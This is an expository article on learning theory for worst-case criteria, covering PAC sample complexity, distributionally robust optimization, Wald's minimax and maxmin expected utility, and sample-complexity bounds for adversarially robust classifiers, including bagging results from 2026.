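# Learning decision rules for the worst case: sample complexity and guarantees against adversaries and shifting distributions

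## What does it mean to learn a rule for the worst case?

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of how well a rule chosen from a limited number of examples will perform on new cases. A rule here is anything that turns an input into an output, such as a spam filter or a formula that turns a patient's measurements into a diagnosis. In the ordinary version of the theory, the new cases come from the same source as the examples, and the goal is to make few errors on average. In the worst-case version, the goal is a guarantee that holds for every environment in some set. An environment is whatever may arise naturally or be chosen by an opponent, such as a small alteration of an input, a different population or a response to an action. The "adversary" need not be anyone hostile, since the word is mostly shorthand for a maximum in a formula.

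### Learning when the average is the goal

Leslie Valiant introduced the standard model of learning from examples, called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in 1984. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) describe it as follows in *Understanding Machine Learning*. The learner receives n input-label pairs drawn independently from an unknown distribution D. A loss function measures how bad each prediction is; the simplest assigns 1 to a wrong label and 0 to a right one. A rule's risk, or true loss, is its expected loss on a new pair from D.

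The learner also has a hypothesis class H, a fixed set of candidate rules, and must output a rule whose risk is at most ε above that of the best rule in H. Because any sample can be unrepresentative, the learner is allowed to fail with probability at most δ. Its output is then "probably approximately correct", where "probably" means with probability at least 1 − δ and "approximately" means within ε. The sample complexity is the smallest sample size n that suffices.

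The obvious method is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which computes each rule's average loss on the sample and outputs the rule with the lowest. This works if the sample losses of all the rules are simultaneously close to their true losses, a property called uniform convergence. Suppose every rule's sample loss is within ε of its true loss. Then the ERM rule's true loss is at most its sample loss plus ε. Its sample loss is no higher than that of the best rule in the class, which is at most the best rule's true loss plus ε. So the ERM rule's true loss is within 2ε of the best rule's.

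How many examples does uniform convergence take? For one rule fixed in advance, and losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the average over n independent examples misses the true loss by more than ε. The bound is 2·exp(−2nε²). With |H| rules, the chance that the sample misleads about at least one of them is at most |H| times as large. Set that product equal to δ and solve for n:

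n = ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²)

With 1,000 rules, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about ln(40,000)/0.02 ≈ 530 examples are enough for ERM to come within 0.2 of the best rule with probability at least 95%. To come within 0.1, the learner must halve ε, which quadruples the number of examples to about 2,120. The number of rules matters much less because the number of examples grows only with its logarithm. Having a million rules instead of a thousand raises 530 to only about 875.

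Those figures are for the agnostic case, in which the learner does not assume that any rule in H is perfect. The realizable case, in which some rule in H has zero loss, requires considerably fewer examples. A rule with error above ε makes no mistake on n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, so ln(|H|/δ)/ε examples are enough to reveal a mistake by every such rule with probability at least 1 − δ. For the same 1,000 rules, about 100 examples bring the error below 0.1.

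Neither formula helps when H is infinite, as most interesting classes are. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis replaced the size of the class with what is now called the VC dimension, d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, suppose each rule labels a number 1 if it falls inside some interval and 0 otherwise. On two points, intervals can produce all four labelings. On three points they cannot produce 1, 0, 1, because an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one, so the VC dimension of intervals is 2. Although the class is infinite, it can produce only 5,051 of the more than 10³⁰ possible labelings of 100 points, and what a sample can reveal depends only on the labelings the class can produce.

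Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that, for binary classification with the 0–1 loss, finite VC dimension, uniform convergence and learnability are equivalent. When the VC dimension d is finite, the agnostic sample complexity is proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε². A proper learner must output a rule from H, while an improper learner may output any rule, such as a majority vote of several rules. ERM is proper and succeeds whenever any method does, so in ordinary binary classification a proper learner can learn every learnable class.

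This theory already includes a worst case. Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, points out that the bounds for ERM don't depend on D, so they hold even if an opponent who knows the learner's method makes D as hard as possible. Without a restricted class, the opponent can defeat any learner whose sample is smaller than half the number of possible inputs. There is a distribution that some function labels perfectly but on which the learner has at least a 1/7 chance of an error rate of 1/8 or more. In this setting, the opponent chooses D only once, before the learner draws the sample, and the test data come from the same D as the training data. Worst-case learning in the stronger sense lets the opponent act again.

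### The largest loss as the goal

Suppose a clinic has two rules for detecting a disease from a blood test, and two populations to test. Rule A is wrong for 5% of the first population and 30% of the second. Rule B is wrong for 15% of each.

| | Population 1 | Population 2 | Average, equal weights | Average, 90% weight on population 1 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 5% | 30% | 17.5% | 7.5% | 30% |
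| Rule B | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

If the first population has weight w, rule A's average error in percent is 5w + 30(1 − w), or 30 − 25w, which is below 15 only when w exceeds 0.6. If nine tenths of the pooled records come from the first population, a learner who runs ERM on them will very probably choose A once the sample is large enough. The PAC guarantee will then hold, even though A gives the wrong answer for three in ten patients in the second population. Under the worst-case criterion, B is better whatever the weights.

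The general form of that criterion needs an uncertainty set, the set of environments against which the rule must perform well. When its members are distributions P, the worst-case risk of a rule h is the largest expected loss over the set:

worst-case risk of h = sup over P of E_P[loss of h]

"Sup" (supremum) is the maximum, or the least upper bound where no maximum exists, and E_P is the average when the cases come from P. The learner looks for the h with the smallest worst-case risk, hence "min-max". As in standard PAC learning, the output must meet a target with probability at least 1 − δ. Here, its worst-case risk should be within ε of the lowest that any rule in H attains. The sample sizes needed may differ from those for standard PAC learning.

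In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) compare distributionally robust optimization (DRO) with two related approaches. Stochastic programming minimizes expected loss under one known distribution. Robust optimization, which they trace to a 1973 proposal by Soyster, uses no probabilities and minimizes the loss at the worst single outcome in a set. It can be too conservative because it treats rare and common outcomes alike. DRO lies between the two, minimizing the worst expected loss over a set of distributions. They credit the first DRO study to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 examined how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

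With rewards instead of losses, the learner uses the maximin rule, which picks the action whose lowest expected reward over the set is highest. The objective is then a sup of an inf (infimum, the counterpart of a minimum). If reward is the negative of loss, the same action also minimizes the highest expected loss over the set.

Which rule has the better worst case depends on which environments the set contains. If the clinic knows that the first population makes up between 70% and 90% of its patients, and cares about the average over all of them, then rule A's worst case is 12.5%, at a weight of 0.7, and A beats B after all. A set that contains every distribution is useless, because for any fixed classifier, some distribution puts all its weight on one input with the label that the classifier gets wrong. Every classifier therefore has worst-case risk 1, and the criterion gives no basis for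 choosing among them.

The choice of rule can also depend on whether we compare rules by their worst-case loss or by their worst-case excess risk. A rule's excess risk is its loss on a distribution minus the lowest loss any rule in the class has there. Suppose a class has only two rules. Rule C errs on 10% of an easy population and 40% of a hard one, and rule D errs on 25% and 38%. D has the lower worst-case loss, 38% against 40%. But C's excess risk is 0 points on the easy population and 2 on the hard one, while D's is 15 and 0, so C has the lower worst-case excess risk. Leonard Savage proposed a criterion of the second kind, minimax regret. The distinction matters most when some environments are hard for every rule.

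### Wald's game and the set of priors

Abraham Wald introduced the worst-case criterion to statistics. MacTutor's online biography *Abraham Wald* traces the essentials to a 1939 paper in which he treated estimation and hypothesis testing as special cases of one decision problem and defined loss functions, risk functions and minimax rules. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *Towards Machine Wald*, describe his theory as a game against the Universe. The Universe picks a distribution μ from an admissible set. The statistician, who sees only data from μ, picks a procedure θ for turning data into an estimate and incurs the expected error of θ under μ. The best procedure is the θ that minimizes the supremum of this error over all admissible μ. Wald drew on John von Neumann's game theory, which he cited. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, he used theorems about zero-sum two-person games to prove that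 minimax solutions exist under fairly weak conditions.

A warm-up problem from Owhadi and Scovel illustrates the Universe's move. If a quantity lies between 0 and 1 and has a mean of at most m, the largest possible probability that it reaches some level a above m is m/a. With m = 0.1 and a = 0.5, this is 20%, attained by the distribution that puts weight 0.2 on 0.5 and the rest on 0. Nobody would expect to meet that distribution in practice, but it is in the set, so a bound that must hold for the whole set has to allow for it.

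Wald's criterion left open why a sensible person should adopt it. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler approached the question through preferences, starting with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and urn B holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn pays $100. People tend to be indifferent between the colours within each urn, but they tend to prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B. No single probability fits that pattern, because red and black from urn B would each need a probability below one half, and the two must sum to one.

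In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) adopt the explanation that the person has too little information about urn B to form a single prior (a probability distribution held before any evidence). In their model, the person instead holds a set of priors and values each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. If the set puts the share of black balls anywhere from 40% to 60%, and utility is measured in dollars, either bet on urn B is worth $40, while a bet on urn A is worth $50. If a fair coin decides which colour of urn B to bet on, the gamble wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains, so it is also worth $50. The mixture is worth more than either bet on urn B alone because each bet does well when the other does badly.

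Classical expected utility theory rules that out. Its independence axiom requires that mixing two options with the same third option never changes which of the two the person prefers. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep this requirement only when the third option is constant, meaning that its prospects do not depend on the unknown state. They add uncertainty aversion, which requires a mixture of two equally good options to be at least as good as either. These two conditions and three routine axioms hold exactly when the person ranks options by their minimum expected utility, for some utility function, over some closed convex set of probability distributions. Such a set is called a credal set when it is taken to represent beliefs. Unless the person is indifferent among all options, the preferences determine the set uniquely.

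The set can also be read as containing the distributions that are objectively possible in a statistical problem. Gilboa and Schmeidler observe that, on this reading, their axioms imply Wald's criterion. Wald had called minimax "a reasonable solution of the decision problem" when no prior exists or the experimenter does not know it. Kuhn and colleagues count the maxmin theory among the theoretical foundations of DRO. Such axioms show what a person who decides by maximin is committed to, but decision theorists still dispute whether anyone should accept that commitment.

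### Where the adversary acts

In some problems the adversary alters each test input separately. The standard example is an image with a change too slight for a person to notice and large enough to flip a classifier's answer. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, writes U(x) for the set of inputs that an adversary may substitute for x, for instance all images in which no pixel differs from x by more than a fixed amount. The robust risk of a rule is the probability that some member of U(x) makes it err:

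robust risk of h = E over (x, y) of [ sup over z in U(x) of 1 if h(z) ≠ y, else 0 ]

Robust ERM, the matching version of ERM, picks the rule with the lowest average loss after the worst permitted change to each training example. In this model the training examples are clean, and the adversary tampers only with test examples.

Realizability is a stronger assumption here because it requires a rule with zero robust risk, and even a rule that makes no ordinary mistakes may have positive robust risk. Pydi and Jog (2022) note in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that zero robust risk is possible only if the two classes of input are at least twice the adversary's reach apart. If a positive case and a negative case are 0.3 apart and the adversary can move each by 0.2, both can land on the same point, and every rule will get one of them wrong.

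An adversary can also act on the distribution as a whole, as in the example of the two populations. It can change the mix of patients, the region they come from, or the year, without altering any individual patient. Worst-case risk is the appropriate measure of how a rule performs under this kind of change.

In other problems, the adversary moves repeatedly. A firm sets a price, a competitor responds, and the firm sets its next price in a market that its last price helped shape. An environment must then specify a response to each action. The formula for n above is no longer justified, because Hoeffding's inequality requires independent examples and the learner's earlier actions now influence what it sees later.

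What an adversary must know also depends on where it acts. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) concludes that attacks on inputs and attacks on the distribution rest on significantly different assumptions. An adversary who shifts the distribution uses knowledge of the true one. An adversary who makes a worst-case perturbation of an input needs at least partial knowledge of how outcomes depend on inputs, but does not need to see the future outcome.

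### What the learner knows about the set

Learning is easiest when the uncertainty set is given explicitly. A learner with a full description of U can, at least in principle, compute a rule's robust loss on every training example. A learner who has fixed a ball of distributions around the data can try to compute the worst distribution in it.

Often the learner has no description of the environments, only samples from each. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David pose a simple case as an exercise, in which one source supplies positive examples, another supplies negative ones, and the learner must reach error at most ε on both. In the realizable case, ordinary learning is enough. The learner draws from the two sources with equal probability and finds a rule with error at most ε/2 on the mixture. The mixture's error is the average of the two separate errors, so neither can exceed ε. This method requires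 errors that can be driven toward zero. With rules A and B from the clinic, the best average at equal weights is 15%, which by itself would allow an error of 30% on one population and none on the other.

Sometimes the learner has neither a description nor samples. Montasser studies learners that can access the perturbations only through an attack procedure, and learners that face arbitrary test inputs but may decline to classify some of them. Another approach is to try to infer the uncertainty set from experience.

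### Inside or outside the average

Robust risk takes the supremum inside the expectation, averaging the loss from the worst change to each input. Worst-case risk takes it outside, as the largest average loss under any one distribution. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a test set consists of two equally likely photographs, which an adversary can brighten or darken. The classifier errs on the first photograph only if it is brightened and on the second only if it is darkened. The error rate is 50% if the adversary must make the same change to both photographs, whichever change it picks, but 100% if it can choose separately for each.

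When both versions permit the same changes, the outside version is never larger than the inside version. Any single change does at most as much damage to each input as the worst change for that input, so it does at most as much damage on average. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use this inequality in their proof of uniform convergence, where the supremum is over rules rather than attacks.

The gap disappears when the set includes enough distributions. If the adversary with the photographs can choose any distribution that results from altering each photograph separately, one choice contains the brightened first photograph and the darkened second. The rule's error rate on that distribution is 100%, the same as in the inside version. The general result uses the ∞-Wasserstein distance, in which two distributions are within ε of each other if we can turn one into the other without moving any probability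 farther than ε. A lemma in *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) shows that if the loss is continuous or takes only finitely many values, the average loss when each example gets its worst perturbation of size up to ε equals the worst average loss over all distributions within ∞-Wasserstein distance ε of the original.

Some condition of that sort is necessary. Pydi and Jog distinguish three adversaries who all act outside the expectation. The first sends each input, given its label, to a fixed destination, the second may randomize the destination, and the third picks any distribution within the ∞-Wasserstein ball. Each adversary's risk is at least as large as the one before, and Pydi and Jog work out when these risks equal one another and the inside version. They also found that the inside version can fail to be well defined, because a set can have a well-defined probability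 while the set of points within ε of it does not. They attribute incorrect proofs in earlier work to carelessness about such details.

Under other measures of distance, the outside version can be larger than the inside one. Suppose that all test inputs sit at 0 and that a rule errs only on inputs at 1 or beyond. If no input may move farther than 0.1, the robust risk is zero. If the limit of 0.1 applies instead to the average movement, as in the more common 1-Wasserstein distance, the adversary can leave 90% of the inputs alone and move the other 10% to 1, causing an error rate of 10%. Moving every input by at most 0.1 also satisfies the average limit, so a bound on worst-case risk over a 1-Wasserstein ball also bounds the robust risk at the same radius. But a rule with zero robust risk can still fail under a shift that moves a few inputs a long way.

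## When do ordinary sample-size arguments carry over to the worst case?

When the sample gives an accurate estimate of each rule's loss in every environment, a short inequality extends most of the uniform-convergence argument for ERM to the worst case. The argument can fail when an adversary has unlimited ways to alter each input, and for some classes robust ERM then fails at every sample size.

### From every loss to the largest loss

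Write L(h, e) for the true expected loss of rule h in environment e, and L̂(h, e) for the learner's estimate of it. The natural estimate of the worst-case risk, sup_e L(h, e), is sup_e L̂(h, e). Its error satisfies

sup_e L̂(h, e) − sup_e L(h, e) ≤ sup_e |L̂(h, e) − L(h, e)|

and the same holds with L and L̂ swapped on the left. To see why, call the right-hand side G. In each environment the estimate is at most the true loss plus G, and the true loss is at most its own supremum. So no estimate exceeds the true supremum by more than G, and neither does the largest estimate.

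A learner can estimate a rule's worst error rate without correctly identifying the worst population. Suppose the rule's true error rates in two populations are 14% and 15%, and the sample estimates are 17% and 13%. The first population wrongly appears to be the worst. But the estimated worst error rate, 17%, is only 2 points above the true worst rate of 15%, while the estimate for the first population is 3 points too high.

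Suppose the estimates are within ε for every rule and every environment at once. Each rule's measured worst-case risk is then within ε of its true worst-case risk, so the usual argument for ERM still applies, and the rule with the lowest measured worst-case risk is within 2ε of the lowest in the class. The same bound holds for maximin rules, since infima obey the same inequality. For worst-case excess risk, the learner must also estimate the lowest loss in the class on each distribution. This doubles the possible error, so the chosen rule is within 4ε of the best.

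### Samples from k distributions

Suppose the uncertainty set consists of k distributions and the learner draws n examples from each. There are k|H| pairs of a rule and a distribution. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of a misleading average for each pair, and adding up those chances (a union bound) gives

n = ln(2k|H|/δ) / (2ε²) per distribution

In the earlier example, with 1,000 rules, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learner needed about 530 examples from one distribution. With ten distributions, it needs ln(400,000)/0.02 ≈ 645 from each, or about 6,450 in all. With probability at least 95%, the worst-case risk of the chosen rule is then within 0.2 of the lowest in the class. Coming within 0.1 takes four times as many examples, about 25,800.

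Going from one distribution to ten adds only 115 examples to what the learner needs from each. Almost all of the increase in the total comes from having to sample ten distributions. For an infinite class of VC dimension d, the same reasoning gives a total proportional to k(d + ln(k/δ))/ε² for k distributions. A learner that chooses which distribution to sample as it goes can use far fewer examples.

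The same 6,450 examples are enough for an infinite uncertainty set, made up of all mixtures of the ten distributions. A rule's error rate on any mixture is a weighted average of its ten error rates, so it can't exceed the largest of them. A clinic that doesn't know how its patients divide among ten populations can therefore protect itself against every possible division.

In some problems even the factor of ten disappears. Suppose the ten environments are ten fixed changes to photographs from a single source, such as brightening or darkening them all. The learner can apply all ten changes to the same photographs. The union bound doesn't require the ten estimates to be independent, so 645 photographs are enough in total.

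### When the adversary alters each input separately

An adversary who can choose a different change for each photograph is harder to handle. An environment is now a plan that assigns a perturbation to every possible input, and no sample can estimate a rule's loss under all such plans at once. For example, a rule may be right on every original photograph and wrong on every darkened one. If a plan darkens only the photographs in the sample, the rule's measured loss is 1, but its true loss is 0 as long as no single photograph has positive probability. This gap is the largest possible, so the inequality gives no useful bound.

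Yet this rule's robust risk is easy to estimate, since its empirical and true values are both 1 because another plan darkens everything. Uniform accuracy over all environments is sufficient for a good estimate of the worst case, but not necessary.

Taking the maximum over perturbations first, as robust risk does, avoids this problem. Each example then has a single robust loss, 0 or 1, so robust ERM is ordinary ERM with a different loss, and Hoeffding's inequality applies without change. With 1,000 rules, 530 examples suffice, or about 100 in the realizable case, regardless of how many perturbations the adversary has.

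So the ordinary arguments carry over to finite classes. For infinite classes, it depends on how many patterns of robust losses the class can produce on a sample. In ordinary classification, the losses have the same VC dimension as the class. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) point out in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that robust ERM works whenever the robust losses have finite VC dimension, with a sample size proportional to it. But this dimension can be much larger than d, the VC dimension of the class itself.

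It stays under control if the adversary has at most k options for each input, the case that Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2022), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning*, study. A counting argument shows why. By a standard result called Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d can label M points in at most (eM/d)^d ways, where e ≈ 2.718 and M is at least d. With m examples and k perturbations of each, there are at most mk points to label, and their labels determine all m robust losses. To produce every one of the 2^m possible patterns of losses, the class would need

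2^m ≤ (emk/d)^d

which fails once m exceeds some multiple of d·log k. For d = 10 and k = 1,000, m can be at most 153. Raising k to a million raises the limit only to 260.

Combined with the ordinary bound for the realizable case, this gives a sample complexity of about d·log(k)/ε, up to further logarithmic factors. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, credits Attias and colleagues with this bound for a single run of robust ERM. Attias and colleagues also model learning as a zero-sum game between the learner and the adversary, in which the learner may mix several rules. Their bound for this problem, which does not assume realizability, is of order kd/ε², up to logarithmic factors. An earlier bound covered only finite classes and grew as 1/ε⁴.

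Even the logarithm of the number of possible perturbations can be large. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If the adversary can raise or lower each by up to 8 levels, it has 17^3072 options, and the natural logarithm of that is about 8,700. The bound on the number of examples is then thousands of times the bound for ordinary learning, and it is infinite if the perturbations vary continuously.

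### Bounds from the size of the weights

For linear rules and neural networks, there is a route that avoids counting perturbations. It uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can match random noise. Give each of the n examples a random sign, +1 or −1, and find the function in the class whose values correlate best with those signs. The average of that best correlation over all choices of signs is the class's Rademacher complexity. A class that can match pure noise can also fit the accidents of a sample. If losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ every rule in the class satisfies

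true loss ≤ sample loss + 2 × (Rademacher complexity of the losses) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) observe in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* that the Rademacher complexity bound also holds for robust losses, since they lie in the same range as ordinary losses. The remaining question is how much an attack adds to the complexity.

A linear rule multiplies each of an input's N coordinates by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the sign of the total. Its margin on an example is that total times the true label, so a positive margin means a correct answer. Suppose the adversary can move every coordinate by up to r. The most damaging attack pushes each coordinate against its weight, and it lowers the margin by exactly r times the sum of the absolute weights. If the class caps the ℓp norm of the weights (the p-th root of the sum of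 their p-th powers, ignoring signs) at W, that sum can be as large as W·N^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Averaging over the random signs, Yin and colleagues find that the attack adds at most

r·W·N^(1/q) / √n

to the complexity of the margins. They also prove that the complexity under attack is never below the ordinary complexity, nor below a constant times this extra term, so their bound is tight up to a constant factor.

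The choice of norm determines whether the extra term grows with the number of coordinates, N. The term grows with √N if the class caps the Euclidean length of the weights (p = 2), but it doesn't depend on N if the class caps the sum of their absolute values (p = 1), because the exponent 1/q is then zero. For the 784-pixel images of handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, √N is 28. With r = 0.1 and W = 1, the extra term for p = 2 is 2.8/√n, so it takes 784 examples to bring it down to 0.1. For p = 1 the term is 0.1/√n, which is already 0.1 with one example. However, the p = 1 class is smaller, since its rules can't spread substantial weights over many pixels.

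These bounds assume that the weights are limited in size and that the loss is bounded, never rises as the margin grows, and changes at a limited rate. The 0–1 loss fails the last condition because it jumps at zero margin. The guarantee therefore uses a smoother loss that is never below the 0–1 loss. This guarantee is useful only if the rule gets most training examples right with some margin to spare, even under attack. Yin and colleagues consider adversaries who can change each coordinate by at most r. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) extends the analysis of linear rules to perturbations measured in any ℓp norm.

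For neural networks with bounded weights, Yin and colleagues prove that the complexity under attack grows at least as fast as √N, while a known bound for the ordinary case grows only with the logarithm of the network's dimensions. Their MNIST experiments are consistent with this, as the gap between robust training and test error widened as the number of coordinates grew. Penalizing the sum of the absolute weights reduced the gap.

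Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal proved, however, that such attacks don't raise the VC dimension of linear rules, a result that Yin and colleagues cite. That dimension already grows with the number of coordinates, N, so there was no N-independent bound for the attack to remove. Their result also means that robust ERM can learn linear rules in any fixed number of dimensions even though each input has infinitely many perturbations, so infinite perturbation sets cause problems only for certain classes.

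### A class that no proper learner can learn

Adversarial training, the practical counterpart of robust ERM, fits a model to attacked versions of its training examples. Yin and colleagues report that a neural network trained this way on the image dataset CIFAR-10 reached about 96% accuracy on attacked training images but only 47% on attacked test images. That network may simply have needed more data, but Montasser and colleagues constructed a class for which no amount of data is enough for robust ERM.

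The construction uses m points, all with true label +1, spaced so far apart that an adversary who can move an input only a limited distance can't move any two of them to the same place. The class contains one rule for each of the 2^m subsets of these points. For each point in its subset, a rule labels a single location within the adversary's reach of that point −1. It labels everything else +1. No two rules share a −1 location, and none of these locations is one of the m points.

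A rule is vulnerable at a point if the adversary can move the point to a place where the rule errs. Each rule is vulnerable at exactly the points in its subset, and it labels all m points correctly when there is no attack.

The VC dimension of this class is only 1, because its rules cannot label any two locations in all four ways. If both locations belong to the same rule, no rule gives them different labels. If they belong to different rules, no rule labels both −1. If one of them belongs to no rule, its label is always +1.

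The robust losses, however, take all 2^m patterns on the m points, because there is a rule for every subset. Their VC dimension is therefore at least m, and m can be as large as we like.

This is enough to make robust ERM fail. Suppose m is 1,000, each point is equally likely, and we draw 100 examples. One rule is vulnerable at exactly the points missing from the sample. Its measured robust loss is zero, so robust ERM may choose it, even though its true robust risk is at least 90%.

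A learner could still avoid this mistake, because the class contains the empty subset's rule, which labels everything +1. Montasser and colleagues therefore start with 3m points and keep only the rules that are vulnerable at exactly m of them. The test distribution is uniform over 2m of the points, and the learner doesn't know which. The problem is still realizable, because the rule that is vulnerable only at the m unused points has zero robust risk.

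With m = 1 there are three points, A, B and C, and three rules:

| Points that occur | Robust risk of the rule vulnerable at A | Vulnerable at B | Vulnerable at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| A and C | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| B and C | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose the learner's single example is A. The learner should avoid the rule vulnerable at A, but cannot tell whether the other point that occurs is B or C. If B and C are equally likely, each remaining rule has an equal chance of a robust risk of 0% or 50%, which averages 25%.

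The same reasoning works for any m. After m examples, the learner has seen at most half of the 2m points that occur. Any rule it outputs is vulnerable at m points, and its best choice is a rule whose vulnerable points are all unseen. If the opponent picked the 2m points at random, each unseen point has at least a 1/2 chance of being one of them. On average, then, at least m/2 of the vulnerable points occur in the test distribution, each with probability 1/(2m), so the average robust risk is at least 1/4.

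Since this is an average over the opponent's choices, the learner's expected robust risk is at least 1/4 on at least one distribution. Risk can't exceed 1, so the learner's robust risk on that distribution is above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The argument holds however the learner picks its rule from the class, so replacing the 0–1 loss with a smoother one or adding a penalty on complexity doesn't help.

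For any fixed m the class is finite, so enough examples would still solve the problem. To rule this out, Montasser and colleagues build a separate group of points and rules for every m = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and join all the rules into one class. They also change each rule so that it labels the original points of every other group −1. A rule from another group then errs on every test point, even without an attack. The joined class still has VC dimension 1, but its robust losses have infinite VC dimension. Whatever sample size m a proper learner uses, the opponent can use group m, so no finite number of examples is enough, even though each time some rule in the class has zero robust risk.

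The construction needs a separate location at each point for every rule that is vulnerable there, which means about ten million locations per point when m = 10. The number k of relevant perturbations grows exponentially with m, so the sample size at which proper learners fail grows with log k. Montasser and colleagues conclude that proper learners sometimes can't avoid a factor of log k. The d·log(k)/ε bound for robust ERM is therefore hard to improve by much, although improper learners can avoid this factor.

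This class is contrived, since its rules fail only at isolated locations placed there to defeat the learner. Montasser and colleagues left open whether any neural networks of practical interest behave the same way, so their theorem doesn't explain the gap on CIFAR-10. A milder effect might explain it, in which the adversary increases the number of examples needed but doesn't make learning impossible. Yin and colleagues describe such a result by Schmidt and colleagues about telling apart two round Gaussian clusters in N dimensions. A constant number of examples is enough for ordinary accuracy, whereas robust accuracy takes a number proportional to √N.

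### Learning without uniform convergence

Uniform convergence and learnability coincide in ordinary binary classification, but in robust learning a class can be learnable without uniform convergence. An example is the untrimmed class extended to an infinite sequence of points, with one rule for each finite subset. At every sample size, some rule makes no robust errors on the sample but is vulnerable almost everywhere else, so uniform convergence fails completely. But the class also contains the rule that labels everything +1, and no other rule in the class has a lower robust risk on any distribution, so a proper learner can output that rule without looking at any data.

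A powerful adversary can also make a class with infinite VC dimension easier to learn, by ruling out nearly every rule in it. Montasser and colleagues consider the class of all possible rules on an infinite set of inputs, which has infinite VC dimension, and an adversary who can replace any input with any other. Only the two constant rules, which give every input the same label, can withstand this adversary. In the realizable case, the learner therefore needs only one example to choose between them.

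Every proper learner fails on the trimmed class, yet the problem remains easy. No location fools more than one rule from the same group, so a majority vote of any three of them is right wherever the adversary moves a test point. That vote isn't in the class, so only an improper learner can use it. Montasser relates the failure of robust ERM to the order of two operations, averaging over training samples and choosing the worst perturbation. If robust ERM is run on many independent samples of size n, each resulting rule may be vulnerable at a large share of the test points, so the average robust risk need not shrink as n grows. But if the same perturbation of a test point must be used against all the rules, even the most damaging one fools only about a d/n fraction of them, averaged over test points and up to logarithmic factors.

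## How many examples does it take to withstand any perturbation of an input?

Learning to withstand any perturbation of an input takes about as many examples as learning without an adversary, provided that the learner may output a vote of several rules. This result dates from August 2026. Before then, the best general bound was larger by a factor that could be exponential in the VC dimension.

### The 2019 bound

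In 2019 Montasser and colleagues, who built the class that no proper learner can learn, also proved a positive result. An improper learner can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension d, whatever the adversary may do to an input. Up to a constant factor, the number of examples they needed in the realizable case was

(d·d*/ε)·log(d·d*/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε

The new quantity, d*, is the dual VC dimension, which swaps the roles of rules and inputs. It is the size of the largest set of rules for which every combination of predictions is produced by some input. For linear rules, d* is of the same order as d, but in general it can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1. With d = 10, d* can be 2,047, which makes the product d · d* 20,470.

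The factor d* comes from how their learner builds its vote. It runs robust ERM on many small subsets of the sample, each with size proportional to d. Then it applies boosting, which adds rules one at a time, choosing each to do well where the earlier ones did badly. It stops when at least 5/9 of the rules are right at every permitted perturbation of every training example. About d* of those rules, picked at random, still have a correct majority at all those perturbations. Each rule depends on only about d examples, so about d·d* examples determine the whole vote. The rest of the sample then works much like a test set, and a vote that withstands every attack on those remaining examples will probably withstand attacks on new ones.

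This proof shows that learning is possible, but its algorithm is impractical. On n examples, it runs robust ERM about n^d times, which is 10³⁰ runs for 1,000 examples and d = 10.

### Bagging robust ERMs

Montasser removed d* from the realizable bound in August 2026. In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) published an independent proof in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* and also improved the agnostic bound. The table omits constant factors, and its 2019 row also omits logarithms.

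| | Realizable | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | (d + log(1/δ))/ε | (d + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| Montasser and colleagues, 2019 | (d·d* + log(1/δ))/ε | (d·d* + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| Montasser, 2026 | (d + log(1/δ))/ε | (d·log²n + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026 | (d + log(1/δ))/ε | (d + log(1/δ))/ε² |

No bound that holds for every adversary can improve on the last row by more than a constant factor, because one possible adversary can't change the input at all, and learning against it is just ordinary learning.

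Both 2026 learners use bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. They run robust ERM on many random parts of the sample and combine the resulting rules by vote. Montasser draws each part with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. Hanneke and Shaeiri include each example in a part with probability 1/2 and call this binomial bagging.

A vote can succeed where a single robust ERM fails because even the most damaging perturbation of a test input is misclassified, on average, by only about a d/n fraction of the rules. Suppose first that the adversary must choose one perturbation φ(x) for every input x before the learner draws its sample. The problem is then ordinary learning. With φ fixed, the class still has VC dimension at most d, and robust ERM classifies φ(x) correctly for every training input x because it classifies all the perturbations of x correctly.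 The standard theory then gives the d/n fraction.

An adversary who faces a single rule can inspect it before choosing a perturbation that fools it. The attack then depends on the sample, so the standard theory no longer covers it. If the learner could instead take a majority vote of the rules from every sample it might have drawn, a perturbation would have to fool at least half the rules to fool the vote. The best attack on that vote picks, for each x, the perturbation that fools the largest share of the rules. This attack depends on the distribution but not on any particular sample, so the adversary could have fixed it in advance.

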